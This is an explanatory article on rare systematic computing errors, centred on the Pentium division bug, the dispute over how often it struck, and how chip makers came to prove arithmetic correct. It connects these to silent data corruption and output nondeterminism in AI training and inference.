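# Rare systematic errors and the formal verification of AI components

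## Rare systematic errors, testing and proof

Formal verification uses mathematical proof, with a computer checking every step, to establish that a design or program meets its specification on every allowed input. The specification is a precise written statement of what the design or program must do. Chip makers adopted the method for their arithmetic circuits in the years after 1994, when Intel set aside about $475 million to cover a division error in its Pentium processor. The error was too rare for ordinary tests to reveal. People who build or buy AI systems must similarly decide which parts to prove correct and how far to trust the rest.

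This section concerns silent failures, which are wrong results that come with no crash, warning or other sign of error. A silent failure can come from a defect in a design or its code, physical damage to a single chip, or something a neural network learned wrongly in training. Design defects and learned mistakes are systematic errors, meaning that every copy of the product contains them and goes wrong in the same way whenever the triggering conditions occur. Physical damage affects one device, and engineers call the resulting wrong values silent data corruption. The origin of an error largely determines whether the simplest checks, repeating the computation or running it on a second copy, can expose it.

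### What a repeat or a second copy can expose

A Pentium with the division error gave the same wrong quotient every time, and so did every other Pentium of that design. Repeating the division on the same machine or an identical one therefore could not reveal the error. An independent source, such as a processor of a different design, can reveal a design defect. Repetition can also help when the trigger lies outside the numbers themselves. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a cache controller that malfunctions only in a particular power state. Repeating the calculation a moment later may well give the right result.

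Dixit and colleagues' main example is a damaged chip in Facebook's data centres. Software there used a power function to calculate the size of compressed files. On core 59 of one machine (a core is one of the processing units on a chip), the integer part of 1.1<sup>53</sup> always came out as 0 instead of 156, while 1.1<sup>52</sup> correctly gave 142. The software treated files of size 0 as empty and skipped them, so data went missing. The machine's logs contained no record of the error. Repeating the calculation on core 59 gave 0 each time, but running it on any sound core would have exposed the error at once. Facebook found hundreds of defective processors among hundreds of thousands of machines.

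Other damaged chips are less consistent. *SiliFuzz* (2021) describes an instruction for computing 2<sup>x</sup> − 1 that failed only occasionally on the affected cores, so repeating the computation had some chance of catching the error. When a core failed, it gave the same wrong value each time, but that value differed between cores, so two bad cores would have produced different results even if both had failed.

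A check that runs on the faulty core can also pass when it should fail. *Cores that don't count* (Govindaraju, 2021) reports on cores in Google's fleet that had passed their manufacturing tests but still occasionally computed wrongly. A passage from the paper, reproduced in the blog post *Unreliability At Scale* (2021), describes one core that encrypted data incorrectly. Decrypting the data on the same core restored the original, but decrypting it anywhere else produced gibberish.

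Comparing machines works for AI training too. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) took fifteen machines that had failed a cloud provider's checks, paired each with a sound one, and trained the same language model on both. Sound machines produced identical results, so any difference came from the defective partner. But the differences tended to come in bursts separated by long stretches of identical results, and three of the fifteen machines showed none in the first experiment, so a short comparison can easily miss a defective machine.

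Detecting errors by duplication also takes twice the computation, and correcting them takes three times, because it requires three copies and a vote, according to *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026). A check that needs less computation looks for special values such as infinity or "not a number", the code for an undefined result. Tung and colleagues simulated permanent faults in a data-centre GPU, the graphics processor on which most AI models run, and found that only 1.01% of the corrupted values were of that kind. About half were zeros. Since one fault can corrupt thousands of values, the check may catch more than 1% of faults, but it is not reliable enough to depend on.

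Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, injected faults into the matrix multiplications of small language models during training. They flagged suspicious updates and recomputed only the latest training step, which limited the damage. Recomputing works only if the fault does not recur, so it would not have helped with core 59, where the fault recurred.

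A network's learned mistakes are stored in its weights, the numbers it acquires in training, so a second server running the same weights has the same mistaken tendencies. Repeating a question is still more informative than repeating a calculation on a division circuit, because a language model normally picks each word at random from a list of likely ones, and a weakness often shows up as answers that vary. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Repeats and rewordings therefore expose many learned mistakes, but not the ones a model makes every time.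 Using another company's model is not a sure remedy either, because models from several providers failed the mug question.

### Rounding, and what counts as a wrong result

Calling a result wrong requires knowing the right one, and in computer arithmetic the right one is rarely exact. Most numerical work uses floating-point arithmetic, which stores each number as a fixed count of significant digits and a scale. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from Thinking Machines, gives an example with three decimal digits. The sum of 1230 and 23.4 is 1253.4, which does not fit, so the computer keeps 1250. Adding 23.4 again gives 1273.4, which rounds to 1270. But adding the two small numbers first gives 46.8, and 1230 plus 46.8 rounds to 1280. The results differ only because the order of addition changed, and neither is a malfunction.

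A single operation has no such freedom. An engineering standard from the IEEE, a professional body, requires a division to return the exact quotient rounded by a stated rule, so each division has one correct answer down to the last digit. The Pentium's wrong quotients violated this standard. A long sum has one correct answer only if someone also fixes the order of the additions.

AI systems often don't fix the order in which they add numbers, which makes comparing copies less reliable. Thinking Machines sent one request to a language model 1,000 times, with the random choice of words switched off, and got 80 different answers. All of them agreed for the first 102 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Then 992 placed the physicist Richard Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". The differences came from the order of addition, not from faulty hardware. A server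 handles requests in batches whose size depends on how busy it is, and the matrix multiplications add their terms in a different order for different batch sizes. Once the engineers made the order independent of the batch size, all 1,000 answers matched. In a separate trial, this change increased the time for a job from 26 seconds to 42.

Without that repair, two working servers will occasionally produce different results, and these differences can mask errors from a damaged chip. Altenbernd and Wiesner found that corruption may behave just like harmless numerical noise.

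### Why tests sample and proofs cover every input

A circuit that divides one 64-bit number by another has 2<sup>128</sup> possible pairs of operands, about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup>. A billion machines, each testing a billion pairs a second, would need about eleven trillion years to try them all. AI chips do much of their work on 16-bit numbers, and a pair of those has only 2<sup>32</sup> combinations, around 4.3 billion, which one computer can test quickly. But a single entry in a matrix product may add up thousands of such multiplications, which again have too many possible inputs to test them all.

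Every practical test of such a component is therefore a sample, and a sample can miss errors. Two flaws in the floating-point design of AMD's K7 processor survived some 80 million test cases, about 2 × 10<sup>−31</sup> of the possible pairs of 64-bit operands. David Russinoff found them only when he tried to prove the design correct, as he recounts in *Proof of IEEE Compliance of the AMD-K7 Processor* (1998).

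A proof can cover cases too numerous to test one by one because it reasons about variables instead of particular numbers. For example, any two even numbers can be written as 2a and 2b, where a and b are integers. Their sum is 2(a + b), which is also even, so one line covers infinitely many cases. A proof about a divider treats its operands the same way, but it may run to thousands of steps, so a program has to check it.

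A formal proof shows that a mathematical model of a system meets a mathematical specification. *Floating-Point Verification* (Harrison, 2007), a survey by an Intel engineer, places this proof within a chain that runs from what people actually require, to the specification, to the model, to the system itself. The proof assumes that the specification captures what people need and that the silicon behaves like the model. Core 59 might have been a copy of a fully proved design with one weak transistor, and the proof would not have helped. Learned mistakes, by contrast, tend to escape because nobody knows how to write the specification. Anyone can understand "the number of mugs without steam", but no agreed formula defines it over the pixels of a photograph.

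Proof and testing can also be combined. Harrison describes a method for verifying square-root algorithms in which a general argument covers nearly all inputs and identifies the few exceptions, which engineers then check one at a time. Some proofs are deliberately limited in scope. One analysis of the Airbus A380's flight software established that, under reasonable assumptions about the software's environment, no calculation could exceed the largest number the format can hold, but it did not establish that the software was otherwise correct.

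### The main kinds of proof tool

The tools trade automation against generality. Solvers for propositional logic, which work on variables that are either true or false, are at the automatic end. An engineer might use one to search for an input that makes two circuits give different outputs. If the search ends without finding one, the circuits are equivalent, and no person had to guide the proof. But these solvers can only check properties described in bits, which is easy for an adder and harder for division and square root. Harrison judges the approach quite impractical for functions like the sine, because their natural definitions concern real numbers.

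Model checking examines the states a system can reach and tests a rule about its behaviour over time, for instance that every request on a shared connection eventually gets a reply. Intel applied it to the protocols for such connections, according to Harrison (2005) in *Floating-Point Verification*, a talk with the same title as the later survey. Model checking is also automatic, and when the rule fails, the tool can usually produce the steps that led to the failure. However, each added component multiplies the number of states, which makes large systems hard to check. Harrison (1999), in *Formal Verification of Floating-Point Arithmetic*, objected that methods of this kind soon reach practical capacity limits and force engineers to write the specification in a small fragment of mathematics.

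A theorem prover, such as HOL Light, ACL2 or Lean, can handle far more mathematics than an automatic tool, including real numbers. One proof can establish that an adder design is correct for every width, whereas an automatic tool would typically have to check the 32-bit and 64-bit versions separately. But someone has to supply the argument, and in a 2007 survey Harrison identified the expertise this requires as the main obstacle to wider use. AI now does part of this work, and Kelly and colleagues mention AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. How much effort theorem proving takes is therefore less settled now than when chip makers first considered it.

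### The layers between a request and an answer

Answering a question typed into a chatbot involves several different technologies. The question first reaches the serving software, such as the open-source vLLM or SGLang, which groups requests from many users into batches, passes them through the model and returns each answer to the person who asked. Serving software is ordinary code and has the usual kinds of design defects.

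For each position in the answer in turn, the model scores every token in its vocabulary, and a component called the sampler turns the scores into probabilities and picks one token. The sampler's rule fits in a few lines of mathematics, so a specification is easy to write.

The scores come from a long series of matrix multiplications and related operations. Programmers write these operations in a high-level language, and a compiler translates them into instructions for the chip. Ma and colleagues relied on the XLA compiler to keep the instructions in the same order on both machines of a pair. Compiler defects are hard to track down because the code a reviewer reads can be correct even when the compiler translates it incorrectly.

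The operations run as GPU kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication. A kernel divides its work among many processing units and then combines the partial sums, which sets the order of addition. If a kernel mishandled one unusual matrix size, every server running it would give wrong results for that size.

The chip can contain a design defect like the Pentium's or physical damage like core 59's. How much output the damage corrupts depends heavily on where it is. In simulations by Tung and colleagues, faults in the control logic often corrupted 20% to 75% of the output of one of the GPU's processor blocks, while faults in the arithmetic units usually corrupted far fewer values. But the arithmetic units take up most of the chip's area, so they account for most of the faults.

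The weights are the data that this hardware and software multiply. The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion of them, set by the training procedure rather than by an engineer, so there is no design document to check them against. If the weights lead to the wrong number, the system will miscount the mugs even when the server, compiler, kernel and chip all work perfectly.

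## The Pentium division error and the dispute over its rate

The Pentium divided about twice as fast as its predecessor, the Intel 486, because each step of a division produced two binary digits of the quotient instead of one. The method is called SRT division, after Sweeney, Robertson and Tocher, who invented it independently in the late 1950s. By 1993 other companies had already built it into their chips. Ken Shirriff thinks Intel should have been able to do the same without a mistake (*Intel's $475 million error*, 2024).

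### How the chip divided

In school long division, every digit of the answer has to be right. To divide 87 by 3, a pupil writes 2, has 27 left over, and then writes 9. A pupil who guesses 3 for the first digit must start again, because 3 × 30 is 90, which is more than 87. SRT division can continue from that guess because it allows negative digits. The remainder is −3, the next digit is −1, and 30 − 1 gives 29. Since a later digit can correct a slightly wrong one, the chip can pick each digit quickly from a rough estimate.

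The Pentium worked in base 4 with the digits −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. Multiplying a binary number by 2 only means shifting it one place, whereas a digit 3 would have needed more circuitry. Let r be the part of the quotient that the chip still has to account for. Each step subtracts a digit q and multiplies what remains by 4:

new r = 4 × (r − q)

Later digits can make up for only a limited difference between r and the chosen digit. Even if every remaining digit is a 2, they add only 2 + 2/4 + 2/16 + … = 8/3. So r must stay between −8/3 and 8/3, and it does as long as each digit is within 2/3 of r. When r is 1.5, both 1 and 2 qualify. When r is 2.6, only 2 does. Choosing 0 instead makes the new r 10.4, and later digits can make up for at most 8/3 of that. Edelman (1997), in *The Mathematics of the Pentium Division Bug*, explains that the method sometimes allows a choice between two valid digits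 but never recovers from an invalid one, and calls the common belief that it corrects its own mistakes a misconception.

The chip held a remainder and a divisor, whose ratio is r. It used the leading bits of both to look up the next digit in a table, without calculating r directly. The lookup used seven bits of the remainder and four of the divisor, so the table had 2<sup>11</sup>, or 2,048, entries. Five of the entries that a division could reach contained 0 instead of 2.

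Divisions hardly ever reach the five bad entries among the table's 2,048, which lie at its very edge, where r is close to 8/3. They can reach them only because the Pentium took a shortcut. It stored the remainder as two numbers, a sum and a set of carries not yet added in, and added only their leading bits to find its place in the table. The result could be one cell too low. Edelman shows that a division can reach a bad cell only from the cell directly below it, and only if the fifth to tenth binary places of the divisor are all ones. Numbers slightly below 3, 9, 15, 21 or 27 have this pattern, as do those numbers multiplied or divided by powers of two. A division also cannot reach a bad cell before the ninth step, so the first eight base-4 digits are always right.

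### A wrong division, worked through

The best-known example is 4195835 divided by 3145727. Tim Coe, a chip designer at another company who did not own a Pentium, found it. In *Inside the Pentium FDIV Bug*, Coe explains how he worked out the design of Intel's divider from 23 wrong results that someone had posted online, and then predicted which other divisions would fail. He tried this division on a Pentium in a computer shop, and it failed as predicted.

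The chip first scales both numbers to lie between 1 and 2, which halves the quotient from 1.33382 to 0.66691, and it restores the factor of 2 at the end. The digits below come from Coe, and r follows from the formula above.

| Step | r before the step | Digit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.66691 | 1 |
| 2 | −1.33236 | −1 |
| 3 | −1.32944 | −1 |
| 4 | −1.31775 | −1 |
| 5 | −1.27098 | −1 |
| 6 | −1.08393 | −1 |
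| 7 | −0.33572 | −1 |
| 8 | 2.65712 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.62848 | 0 (should be 2) |

With the correct digit, r after step 9 would be 2.51, which is within the limit. With 0 instead, r is 10.51. The remainder, which is r times the scaled divisor of about 1.5, is then 15.77. But the chip can only hold remainders between −8 and 8, so the number wraps round, as a car's mileage counter does, and becomes −0.23, which is exactly 16 too low.

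The division continues normally from −0.23. After nine multiplications by 4, a loss of 16 corresponds to 16/4<sup>9</sup> in the scaled dividend, or 256 in the original number. The Pentium's answer, 1.33373907, is therefore the correct answer to a different problem, 4195579 divided by 3145727. The error was silent because the wrapped remainder is an ordinary number within the permitted range, and nothing later in the calculation looks unusual.

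The error is about 61 parts per million, according to *Pentium Division Bug Revisited*, which reprints a 1995 article from MathWorks, the maker of the mathematical software MATLAB. This is close to the worst case, and most wrong quotients were off only in much later digits.

### Why the entries were missing

Intel said its engineers had calculated the table correctly, but a script that transferred it to the chip design left out a few entries.

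Shirriff examined a faulty Pentium under a microscope and reconstructed the table from the pattern of transistors. He found 16 missing entries, all along the upper edge of the region for the digit 2. Because the chip may read one cell too low, a designer has to lower some of the table's boundaries by 1/8 but must leave the top one in place. In the faulty chip, the upper edge lies where it would if the top boundary had been lowered too. Eleven of the missing entries did no harm because unrelated choices elsewhere in the table happened to keep divisions from reaching them.

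Shirriff's explanation is more convincing, because a copying error would be unlikely to remove only the entries between two mathematically meaningful lines. In *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug*, Pratt (1995) had already suspected the mistake Shirriff describes, without having seen the circuit. Shirriff thinks Intel's account may be true in a narrow sense, if the "script" was the program that calculated the table.

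Comparing the chip with the intended table would expose a copying error, but not a mistake in the intended table. The Pentium had a built-in circuit that read the whole table and computed a checksum, but this did not reveal the mistake because the table held the values Intel had intended. Finding the mistake required a comparison with the definition of division. Pratt adds that tests designed to exercise every part of a circuit will also miss an error like this one, because nobody writes a test for a table entry that they believe no division can reach.

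Robert Colwell, an architect of the later Pentium Pro, gives a third account, in which managers pressed the engineers to shrink the table shortly before release and the engineers relied on a faulty proof that the change was safe. Shirriff doubts this account because Colwell says the table came from the 486, which had no such table. Pratt separately warned that a proof checked only by hand can do harm by making a machine-checked one seem unnecessary. That may well be right, but the Pentium is evidence for it only if the engineers had such a proof.

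Intel fixed the error by filling all the unused cells above the edge with 2 as well, so there was no longer an edge to misplace. This reduced the circuit from 112 rows to 74, although press reports at the time said that Intel had added circuitry.

Chips already sold needed a software repair. Coe worked on one with Cleve Moler of MathWorks, two other specialists and a group of Intel engineers. Before each division, the program would check the divisor for the dangerous pattern. If it found the pattern, it would multiply both the dividend and the divisor by 15/16, which leaves the quotient unchanged but makes the divisor safe. The group had to decide how many consecutive ones the program should look for. In his experiments, Coe had never caused an error with fewer than eight. The group decided not to rely on experiments and looked for a proof. The proof they found showed that an error requires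 at least six ones, but not that it requires eight. Coe later constructed a failing division that a check for eight ones would have missed.

### From Intel's discovery to the replacement offer

Intel itself found the error in 1994. Shirriff dates the discovery to May, while Gwennap dates it to June in *How Bad Is the Pentium FPU Bug?*, published that December in the trade journal *Microprocessor Report*. Two books credit different Intel employees, and Shirriff suspects that people inside the company discovered the error more than once. In a public statement, which MathWorks reproduces, Intel said that the flaw had turned up after several trillion test operations. The company corrected the design for future chips and did not tell its customers.

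Meanwhile Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College in Virginia, was adding up the reciprocals of twin primes (pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13). He had added a Pentium to his group of computers in March. On 13 June he noticed that his count of the primes below 20 trillion disagreed with the published value. *Pentium FDIV flaw* (Nicely, 2011) describes the months of searching that followed. He went through some 3,000 lines of his own code and found a real defect in his compiler, which for a while he took to be the cause.

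On 4 October, with the program rewritten, Nicely found that the Pentium and a 486 gave different sums. He traced the difference to one pair of primes, 824633702441 and 824633702443. He had also been calculating every reciprocal a second way, to many more digits, with software that mostly used whole numbers. But that software still used floating-point arithmetic in places, so the Pentium's error had also affected the check, by a smaller amount, and he needed a different processor to settle the matter. By 22 October he had reproduced the error on three Pentium computers from different manufacturers, the last of them on display in an office supply shop, and had ruled out the compiler and the circuit board.

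He called Intel's technical support on 24 October. Six days later, still without a proper answer, he emailed about a dozen writers and magazines. One recipient passed the message on, and it reached an online forum on 1 November. Andreas Kaiser, a programmer in Germany, then ran his computer for a day to calculate about 25 billion random reciprocals, and posted the 23 failures that Coe later used. The trade newspaper *Electronic Engineering Times* reported the error on 7 November, and CNN followed about two weeks later.

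At first Intel replaced chips only for customers who could persuade one of its engineers that they needed the accuracy. This policy angered people more than the error had. IBM stopped shipping computers with Pentium chips on 12 December, and Intel offered a replacement to everyone on 19 or 20 December, depending on the account. Slater argued in *Intel's Handling of Bug Is Real Problem* that the mistake was understandable but the months of silence were not, since scientists and engineers could have avoided the faulty divisions had they known. He also thought that by staying silent Intel had lost the credibility it needed when it said the error hardly mattered.

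### Intel's 27,000 years and IBM's 24 days

Intel's policy of replacing chips only for users who needed it depended on knowing how often the error would affect a given user. Intel published its estimate on 30 November in *Statistical analysis of floating point flaw in the Pentium processor* (Sharangpani and Barton, 1994). It assumed that every pattern of bits was equally likely in both numbers in a division, which gives one error in about 9 billion divisions. It also assumed that a spreadsheet user performs 1,000 divisions a day, and concluded that such a user would encounter one error in 27,000 years.

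Those inputs do not quite give that result. Nine billion divisions at 1,000 a day take 9 million days, or about 24,600 years. The published number fits an error rate of one in 10 billion, which gives 27,400 years. Intel had quoted that rate to the press in early November, so it most likely used that figure. The discrepancy is trivial compared with the gap between Intel's and IBM's estimates.

IBM Research (1994) objected that people divide prices, percentages and the results of earlier sums, not random patterns of bits. A computer cannot store 4.1 or 1.1 exactly in binary, so 4.1 − 1.1 comes out slightly below 3, and numbers slightly below 3 are among the dangerous divisors. IBM added, subtracted, multiplied and divided short decimal numbers and counted how often the result had a dangerous pattern. The rate ranged from about 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 250, and IBM settled on 1 in 1,000. It then estimated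 that a dangerous divisor gives a wrong quotient for one numerator in 100,000. Multiplying the two rates gives one error in 100 million divisions.

To estimate how often users divide, IBM took a 90 MHz Pentium that carries out 75 million operations a second and assumed that one operation in 16,000 is a division, which gives 4,687 divisions a second. A user who keeps the machine calculating for 15 minutes a day would perform 4.2 million divisions a day and see an error about every 24 days.

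| | Intel | IBM | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divisions per error | 9 billion | 100 million | 90 |
| Divisions per day | 1,000 | 4.2 million | 4,200 |
| Days between errors | 9 million | 24 | about 380,000 |

So the assumption about inputs accounts for a factor of 90, and the assumption about the number of divisions per day accounts for a factor of 4,200. If IBM had accepted Intel's 1,000 divisions a day and changed only the inputs, it would have estimated one error in about 270 years, which would hardly have justified halting sales.

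IBM also calculated that 100,000 customers working this way would have 4,000 errors, which is a daily total based on IBM's inputs. With Intel's inputs, the same 100,000 customers would have about four errors a year.

### What independent experts made of it

IBM bought Pentiums from Intel but also sold competing processors, including the PowerPC. Gwennap called IBM's halt in sales a marketing ploy and pointed out that IBM was a minor seller of Pentium computers and would lose little by it. Intel had reasons to make the problem look small. Both companies had an interest in the dispute, which does not make their numbers wrong, but the numbers have specific weaknesses.

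Gwennap's best objection, which removes most of the larger factor, concerns the figure of 4.2 million divisions a day. When a spreadsheet recalculates, it mostly repeats divisions it has done before. Because the error was systematic, repeating a division that had come out right added no risk. Only new pairs of numbers count, and no ordinary user produces 4.2 million of them a day. Gwennap also noted that most spreadsheets recalculate in a fraction of a second, so 15 minutes of continuous recalculation was implausible.

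Intel's estimate of 1,000 divisions a day was too low for some users. Gwennap estimated that engineering programs, such as circuit or fluid-flow simulations, might perform up to 100 million a day. Even at Intel's own error rate, 100 million divisions a day would produce a wrong result about every three months.

The factor of 90 is harder to judge. Gwennap considered IBM's one in 100 million an extreme upper bound, because IBM had ignored how often people divide by whole numbers, which are safe. In *A Discussion of and Fix for the Pentium FDIV Bug*, Wolfram Research, the maker of the software Mathematica, judged Intel's assumption reasonable for most scientific computing, because square roots, logarithms and similar operations produce digits that look random. It said the assumption might fail for simple arithmetic on short decimals, which produces repeating patterns. But it was not persuaded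 that simple sums lead to actual errors. It had looked for a short expression that would trigger one and found none.

In IBM's example, someone with a contract worth $96,000 over 22.5 months pays tax at 14.66667% and converts months to years by multiplying by 0.083333333. The yearly income after tax should be $43,690.67, but the Pentium gives $43,690.53. Shirriff finds such cases contrived, and adds that anyone who cuts numbers short like this cannot care much about the last digits. His second objection is weak, because IBM's user had kept enough digits for an answer correct to the cent, and the Pentium's answer was 14 cents too low.

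Pratt, a computer scientist at Stanford, measured how much the inputs matter. In one experiment he began with nothing but the number 1 and had a program add, subtract, multiply and divide at random, putting the results back into a pool of 750,000 numbers. A second pool received the same operations with the division error corrected. In 50 million divisions there were 12 errors, or about one in 4 million. In another he took whole numbers up to 100, subtracted a millionth from each, and divided one by another. His results, with the other estimates, cover an enormous range:

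| Numbers being divided | Errors | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Random, single precision (about 7 digits) | 1 in 40 billion | Pratt |
| Random, double precision (about 16 digits) | 1 in 9 billion | Intel, Pratt |
| Results of short decimal sums | 1 in 100 million | IBM Research |
| Results of random calculations starting from 1 | 1 in 4 million | Pratt |
| Divisors very slightly below 3 and similar numbers | 1 in 200,000 | Coe, as cited by Gwennap |
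| Whole numbers up to 100, less a millionth | 1 in 400 | Pratt |

The highest rate in the table is 100 million times the lowest, even though the chip is the same. The rates differ because of the usage profile, meaning how often each kind of input occurs in real use. A program that divides random numbers is no more typical of office use than one that divides 4.999999 by 14.999999, so none of these rates represents Pentium users in general. In the Stanford University News Service's *Error rate of Pentium bug varies widely with application*, Pratt said that only detailed studies could give the rate for a particular application. Edelman went further and wrote that evaluating the risk to Pentium users might be infeasible.

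Pratt's first experiment also showed that counting wrong divisions can understate the damage. For a long time the 12 errors had few consequences. Soon after a thirteenth, wrong results derived from earlier errors began to combine and spread through the pool, producing about 1,700 more wrong results before the errors died out. Counting those, Pratt put the rate at one in 30,000 divisions. Wolfram Research was less worried about this growth, because a well-designed numerical program already has to keep ordinary rounding errors from growing.

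Experience with real machines favours Intel's estimate. Nicely points out that about a million people had used Pentiums for over a year before he reported the error, and none of them had noticed it. If IBM had been right, they would have had about 15 million wrong quotients in a year. The lack of complaints is weaker evidence than it seems, since the errors were silent and, by Gwennap's figures, more than 80% of them fell beyond the sixth digit. Nicely noticed only because he was comparing his results with published values and with other machines. But Wolfram Research did look for errors, running its large collection of tests for Mathematica, and did not find a single natural occurrence. Nicely's workplace also kept two flawed Pentiums in public use for five years and offered a reward to anyone who could show an error they had not contrived, but nobody claimed it.

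Nicely concluded that Intel's analysis was the more realistic, if somewhat optimistic, and that probably fewer than 1% of users would ever be affected. Slater pointed out that if 270,000 people each face one error in 27,000 years, then on average ten of them will get an error each year without knowing it. Gwennap noted that a Pentium would physically fail about once in 200 years and its memory about once in 700, both far more often than Intel estimated for the division error, but that those failures usually crash the machine, so users notice them. He advised that most people could keep their chips, engineers should get a corrected one for future work, and mathematicians should treat everything they had already calculated on a Pentium as suspect.

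## How chip makers came to prove arithmetic correct

The main methods of formal verification were older than the Pentium error, and Intel did not make proof a regular part of chip design until 1999, though most retellings treat the error as the reason the chip industry took up formal verification. In *Formally Verifying Processor Security*, a blog post for the design-software company Cadence, McLellan (2019) gets the dates about right. He writes that Intel's managers demanded that such an error never happen again, and that proofs about the floating-point hardware started in 1996.

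### Before and after the error

From 1990 to 1994 Intel and an industry research fund were already paying university researchers to develop automatic checks for arithmetic circuits, according to O'Leary (2016), in *Chips with Confidence*, a talk by an engineer who joined Intel's effort in 1995. One product of this research was symbolic simulation, which runs a circuit with variables on its inputs in place of particular 0s and 1s, so that one run covers many cases. The British chip maker INMOS had used formal tools by 1988 on the microcode of its T800 processor. (Microcode is the set of small built-in programs that carry out a chip's more complicated instructions.)

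Thomas Lynch, who designed the division method for AMD's K5 processor, set up a verification strategy in 1994 that added proofs, some by hand and some by machine, to the usual testing. *A Mechanically Checked Proof of the AMD5K86 Floating-Point Division Program* (Moore, Lynch and Kaufmann, 1998) describes the strategy but gives only the year, so it may have come before or after newspapers reported the Pentium's division bug in November.

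The influence of the Pentium error is easier to see in AMD's work on the K5 processor in 1995. AMD had not yet manufactured the chip, so it could still correct a mistake in the divider. It could not show its division method to outside mathematicians because the method was secret, and it had no time for a slow review. In May it hired Computational Logic, a firm in Austin, Texas, whose researchers had built the theorem prover ACL2, to check the method. *ACL2 Theorems about Commercial Microprocessors*, by Brock, Kaufmann and Moore, begins its account of the job with the headlines about the Pentium.

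Intel formed a research group for formal verification in early 1995 and recruited specialists. Over the next two years the group proved properties of separate blocks of the Pentium Pro's floating-point unit. In 1997 another flaw was found in that processor, in an instruction that stores a floating-point number as an integer, so the proofs about separate blocks had evidently left gaps. By 1998 the group had verified the whole unit, with a machine-checked argument that the pieces fitted together. Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues describe even this work as essentially a one-off research project in *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine*. The Pentium 4 was the first chip for which Intel's product developers did the proofs themselves.

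The error probably affected when Intel and AMD adopted proof more than whether they did. IBM had no comparable loss, but formal verification still grew there from a narrow side activity into a core method, as Paruthi recounts in a paper on the POWER7 processor. That chip came out in 2010, about a decade after proof became routine at Intel, which is consistent with an expensive failure speeding up adoption. But this compares only two companies, which differed in many other ways.

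### A division theorem, taken apart

A correctness theorem for a divider states that for every dividend p, every divisor d except 0, and every rounding rule the user may choose, the circuit returns the exact quotient p/d rounded by that rule. The statement is short, but it is hard to connect to the circuit because the circuit never computes the exact quotient.

Take the Pentium's method. With r as the part of the quotient that the chip still has to account for, each step picks a digit q and replaces r with 4 × (r − q). After n steps, simple algebra gives

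p/d = q<sub>1</sub> + q<sub>2</sub>/4 + q<sub>3</sub>/4<sup>2</sup> + … + q<sub>n</sub>/4<sup>n−1</sup> + r/4<sup>n</sup>

The last term is the error if the chip stops there. It shrinks quickly as long as r stays small. So the proof needs an invariant, a property that is true at the start and that every step preserves. Here the invariant is that r lies between −8/3 and 8/3.

The invariant holds at the start because the scaled quotient lies between 1/2 and 2. If it holds before a step and the chip picks a digit within 2/3 of r, the new r is at most 4 × 2/3, or 8/3, so the invariant still holds. By induction, it holds after any number of steps. After 34 steps, the error is at most a sixth of the last binary place of a 64-bit quotient, and the sign of the final remainder determines which way to round.

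The correctness of the division now depends on whether the table always supplies a digit within 2/3 of r. The lookup uses only the leading bits of the remainder P and the divisor D, where P = r × D, so each cell has to serve a range of values. Multiplying the requirement by D gives a condition that a program can check cell by cell. For every P and D that can lead to a cell containing q, P and q × D must differ by at most 2/3 of D.

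The ninth step of dividing 4195835 by 3145727 reached the cell for divisors from 1.4375 up to 1.5 and an estimated remainder of 3.875. Because the estimate ignores the low bits, the true remainder could be anywhere from 3.875 to just under 4.125.

- With the correct entry, 2, the difference P − 2D is more than 3.875 − 3, so it is positive. It is also no more than 2/3 of D, because the invariant already limits P to 8/3 of D. The condition holds.
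- With the Pentium's entry, 0, the difference is P itself. The condition then requires P to be no more than 2/3 of D, which is less than 1. But P is at least 3.875, so the proof fails at this cell.

A designer who left the cell empty would reply that no division can reach it. The theorem prover would require a proof of that too, so the designer would have to show that 8/3 of D is always below 3.875 in this column. For D = 1.49 it is 3.97, so the claim is false as it stands, and the failed proof identifies the cell even if nobody suspected it beforehand. A computer can check the whole table almost instantly.

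A proof can fail even when the chip gives correct answers. By this argument the cell looks reachable for any divisor above about 1.453, but the real Pentium could reach it only with divisors very close to 1.5. The same check would also fail on missing entries that were harmless. An engineer can then either find a stronger invariant that rules the cell out or put a 2 in it, as Intel eventually did.

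Academic researchers published similar proofs within about two years of the Pentium news. Bryant checked invariants of a base-4 divider with binary decision diagrams, which store a true-or-false function as a compact graph. Clarke, German and Zhao also verified the SRT algorithm, and Ruess, Shankar and Srivas used the theorem prover PVS to verify dividers in any base. These proofs would have exposed the bad table. But Brock and colleagues point out that the proofs left out floating-point numbers and rounding, so they established less than the statement at the top of this subsection.

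In *A Mechanically Verified Commercial SRT Divider*, Russinoff contrasts his work with earlier published proofs that dealt only with the high-level algorithm and not with a circuit. He used ACL2 to prove the integer divider of AMD's "Llano" processor correct through a series of increasingly detailed models, ending with the register-transfer description, which specifies the chip's registers and the logic between them. For a later AMD processor, "Steamroller", a verified procedure generated the lookup table, as *Computation and Formal Verification of SRT* describes. This removes the step that went wrong at Intel, where people had to get the table's boundaries right.

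### AMD's proofs

The K5 divided differently from the Pentium. To divide by d, its microcode looked up a rough value s for 1/d in a table of 128 entries, then improved it twice by replacing s with s × (2 − s × d). If s is 1% too small, then s × d is 0.99, and multiplying s by 1.01 leaves it only 0.01% too small. After two rounds the relative error was below 2<sup>−28</sup>. The microcode then used s to calculate four large quotient digits, much as in long division, and added them up.

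The proof took nine weeks from the day the outside team first saw the microcode, and only Moore worked on it full time. It needed more than 1,600 definitions and lemmas, many of them basic facts about rounding that nobody had yet put into ACL2. The team found no bugs, and also proved that every intermediate result fitted in its register, which particularly interested the designers.

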